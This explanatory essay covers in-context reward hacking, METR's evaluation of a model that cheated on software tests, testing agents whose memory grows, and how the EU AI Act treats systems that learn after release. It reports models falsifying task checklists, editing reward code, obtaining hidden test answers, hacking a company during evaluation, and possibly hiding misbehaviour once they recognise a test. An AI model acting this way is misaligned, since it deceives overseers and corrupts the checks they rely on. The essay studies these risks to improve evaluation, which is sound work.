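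Random errors in the feedback also matter if a scaffold keeps the attempt with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of an attempt's quality and an unrelated error that varies just as much. The best score out of 20 will be about 2.6 standard deviations of quality above the average, but half of that lead will be due to luck. Quality still improves in this case, but it gets worse when, as with the posts, the changes that raise the score most also do harm.

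### Reward hacking without training

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues called this problem in-context reward hacking and distinguished two ways it can happen. In output refinement, the agent revises a piece of work in response to feedback, as with the posts. In policy refinement, it changes how it approaches a task. For example, an agent that can't make a payment because it has reached its spending limit might learn to evade the limit by splitting the payment into smaller ones.

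In one experiment, a model's tweets became more engaging over repeated revisions, but also more toxic. The readers were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how real people would respond.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model's essay scores with people's. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each. A second copy of GPT-3.5 commented on each version and scored it from 1 to 10. Three human annotators then scored every version by the same written criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

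The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the discussion, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the judge's place in the revision process and not simply from using a model as a judge. When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier discussion, the gap between the judge's and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way.

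*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied a more serious kind of reward hacking. In the checklist task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a file to show research tasks as completed when it hadn't done them. After each failure, the model saw its reward, wrote down how it might do better and tried again with all of this still in its context.

GPT-4o-mini's 2% is far more than chance would explain over repeated attempts. If a behaviour never occurs in 10,000 attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce it in at most about 0.3% of runs. The more capable models falsified the checklist much more often, with rates rising from just above zero on single attempts to as much as 97% with repeated ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers explicitly asked the models to reflect on their low rewards,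 whereas Kwon and colleagues only showed models their scores and found that they mostly ignored them.

These rates don't measure how often models falsify records in ordinary use. The task offered no honest way to earn the reward, because the instructions said it was too late to do the missing work. Models that learned only from their context never edited the code that calculated their reward. But when McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts from such runs, it edited that code in rare cases, in two of three training runs. It never did so after training on successful single attempts. The experiment was small, but it suggests that training can build a trick the model found in its context into its weights and lead it to use worse ones.

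GPT-4's essay scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, but in the other study the stronger models falsified the checklist more often. Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast. A stronger model may be a better judge of essays, which makes the feedback more accurate. In the checklist task, the feedback was wrong by design, and a stronger model was better at finding out what it rewarded.

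### How METR measured a model that cheated

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol cheated by obtaining information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

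METR reports its results as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can run. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a two-hour horizon, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

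Sol's horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the attempts in which it had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably.

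A simple formula shows why the estimate becomes so sensitive. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. If a model succeeds at 90% of ten-hour tasks, its horizon is 90 hours. If it succeeds at 95% of them, its horizon is 190 hours. A few disputed attempts can therefore double the result when a model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks in the test.

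The lowest figure is the best guide to whether Sol does its work as instructed. It may underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR also notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

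METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, examined OpenAI agents' hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored.

### What a test before release leaves out

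Tests before release usually start each task with an empty memory and a standard scaffold. A customer may later connect the same model to company software, let it retry for hours and keep its notes for months. The scaffold alone can change a score greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and the model can store wrong lessons as well as useful ones. A good result before release is therefore evidence about the system as the developer tested it.

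Some developers also test new versions on real users. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes three common ways: putting unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, showing them to some users of an existing product, and giving selected business customers a private preview. A private preview can reveal problems specific to a customer's work that a benchmark would miss. But a two-week preview can't show how an agent will behave once it has accumulated six months of notes.

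A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR found that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour. Such a model might have become better behaved, or better at avoiding detection. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

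### Repeating a test after controlled experience

One way to find out how experience changes a system is to run the same test before and after it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an office agent becomes more likely to falsify records as its memory grows. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model, scaffold and tools, and run the test with an empty memory.
2. Give the agent a planned series of practice tasks in a sandbox, including some in which the feedback rewards a false record.
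3. Save a copy of the memory.
4. Run the original test again, starting every attempt from that copy, so that one test task can't affect the next.

The developer would also need a control group of agents that do the same practice with accurate feedback. If falsified records increase in both groups, a longer memory may be enough to cause the increase. If they increase only after misleading feedback, the agent probably learned to falsify records from the rewards. The developer would need to repeat the practice with the tasks in several different orders too, because Ye and colleagues found that task order can change what a memory system learns.

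The number of attempts adds up quickly. With N test tasks, R attempts at each, S practice series and E tasks in each series, the total is

N × R + S × (E + N × R)

With 100 test tasks, five attempts at each, and five series of 200 practice tasks, the experiment takes 500 + 5 × (200 + 500) = 4,000 attempts, compared with 500 for the original test. A control group adds another 3,500, for a total of 7,500. A run of Continual Learning Bench with Claude Opus 4.8 cost roughly a dollar per task, so an experiment with similar tasks would cost about $7,500. That is little for a large developer, but tasks that take a skilled person many hours would cost far more.

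Time may be a greater obstacle than money. The practice tasks in a series must run one after another, because each depends on the memory left by earlier ones. At ten minutes each, 200 tasks take 33 hours, longer than the five hours between releases of Cursor's Composer.

Detecting rare behaviour requires still more data. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995. Even a large test covers only the experience its designers thought of, while every customer's agent will accumulate a different memory.

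### What the EU AI Act says about learning after release

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, says in its definition that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Recital 12*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that adaptiveness "refers to self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out that the word "may" makes this optional, so a system that never learns after release can still be an AI system under the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

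Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. A system that learns after release may need a new assessment, because *Article 43* requires one after a "substantial modification". CERRE explains that this is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

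Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE reads the rule as also requiring changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It replaced Article 43(3) but left Article 43(4) unchanged. Providers of high-risk systems won't have to comply with these rules until late 2027 or 2028.

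### Does a growing memory count as learning?

Suppose a company uses a high-risk agent to rank job applicants. The model's weights are frozen, but the agent keeps notes on which of its recommended applicants managers hire. After 1,000 applications, it notes that managers rarely hire people with career breaks, and it starts to rank them lower. The note may be accurate about the managers' decisions and still make the rankings unfair.

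There is a good case that this agent "continues to learn" in the Act's sense. Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system, and the scaffold and memory can reasonably be considered part of that system. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that ranks people differently because of its notes. According to the Commission's guidelines, an adapted system may also produce different results for the same inputs. The agent does this if the application it receives counts as the input.

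But if the notes count as part of the input, a new note changes only the input, and the same input still gives the same range of results. The recital also refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance", and someone could argue that a new note changes the performance but not the algorithm. None of these provisions mentions weights or memory, and the Act doesn't explain what "self-learning" requires. The wording can therefore be read to cover a frozen model with a growing memory, but it isn't clear that it does.

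CERRE's paper also doesn't say where notes that an agent writes for itself belong. It gives learning from user interactions as an example of the exception, and it lists new tools, data sources, scaffolding and system prompts among the changes that may affect a system's risks. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the question. CERRE calls for examples of changes that do and don't qualify. Its project received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the rules are.

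If the notes count as continued learning, the provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for them in advance. It can't predict every note, but it could specify what the agent may store, test the agent with different memories, and limit how far its rankings may change. If the notes don't count, this exception isn't available, and a note that affects compliance might require a new assessment. The provider might instead argue that notes are ordinary data and that no modification has taken place.

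Either way, the provider has to monitor a high-risk system after release. Another recital, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. In the recruitment example, a useful plan would compare rankings with and without the agent's notes, because the agent would seem to be improving if the provider looked only at how often managers accept its recommendations.
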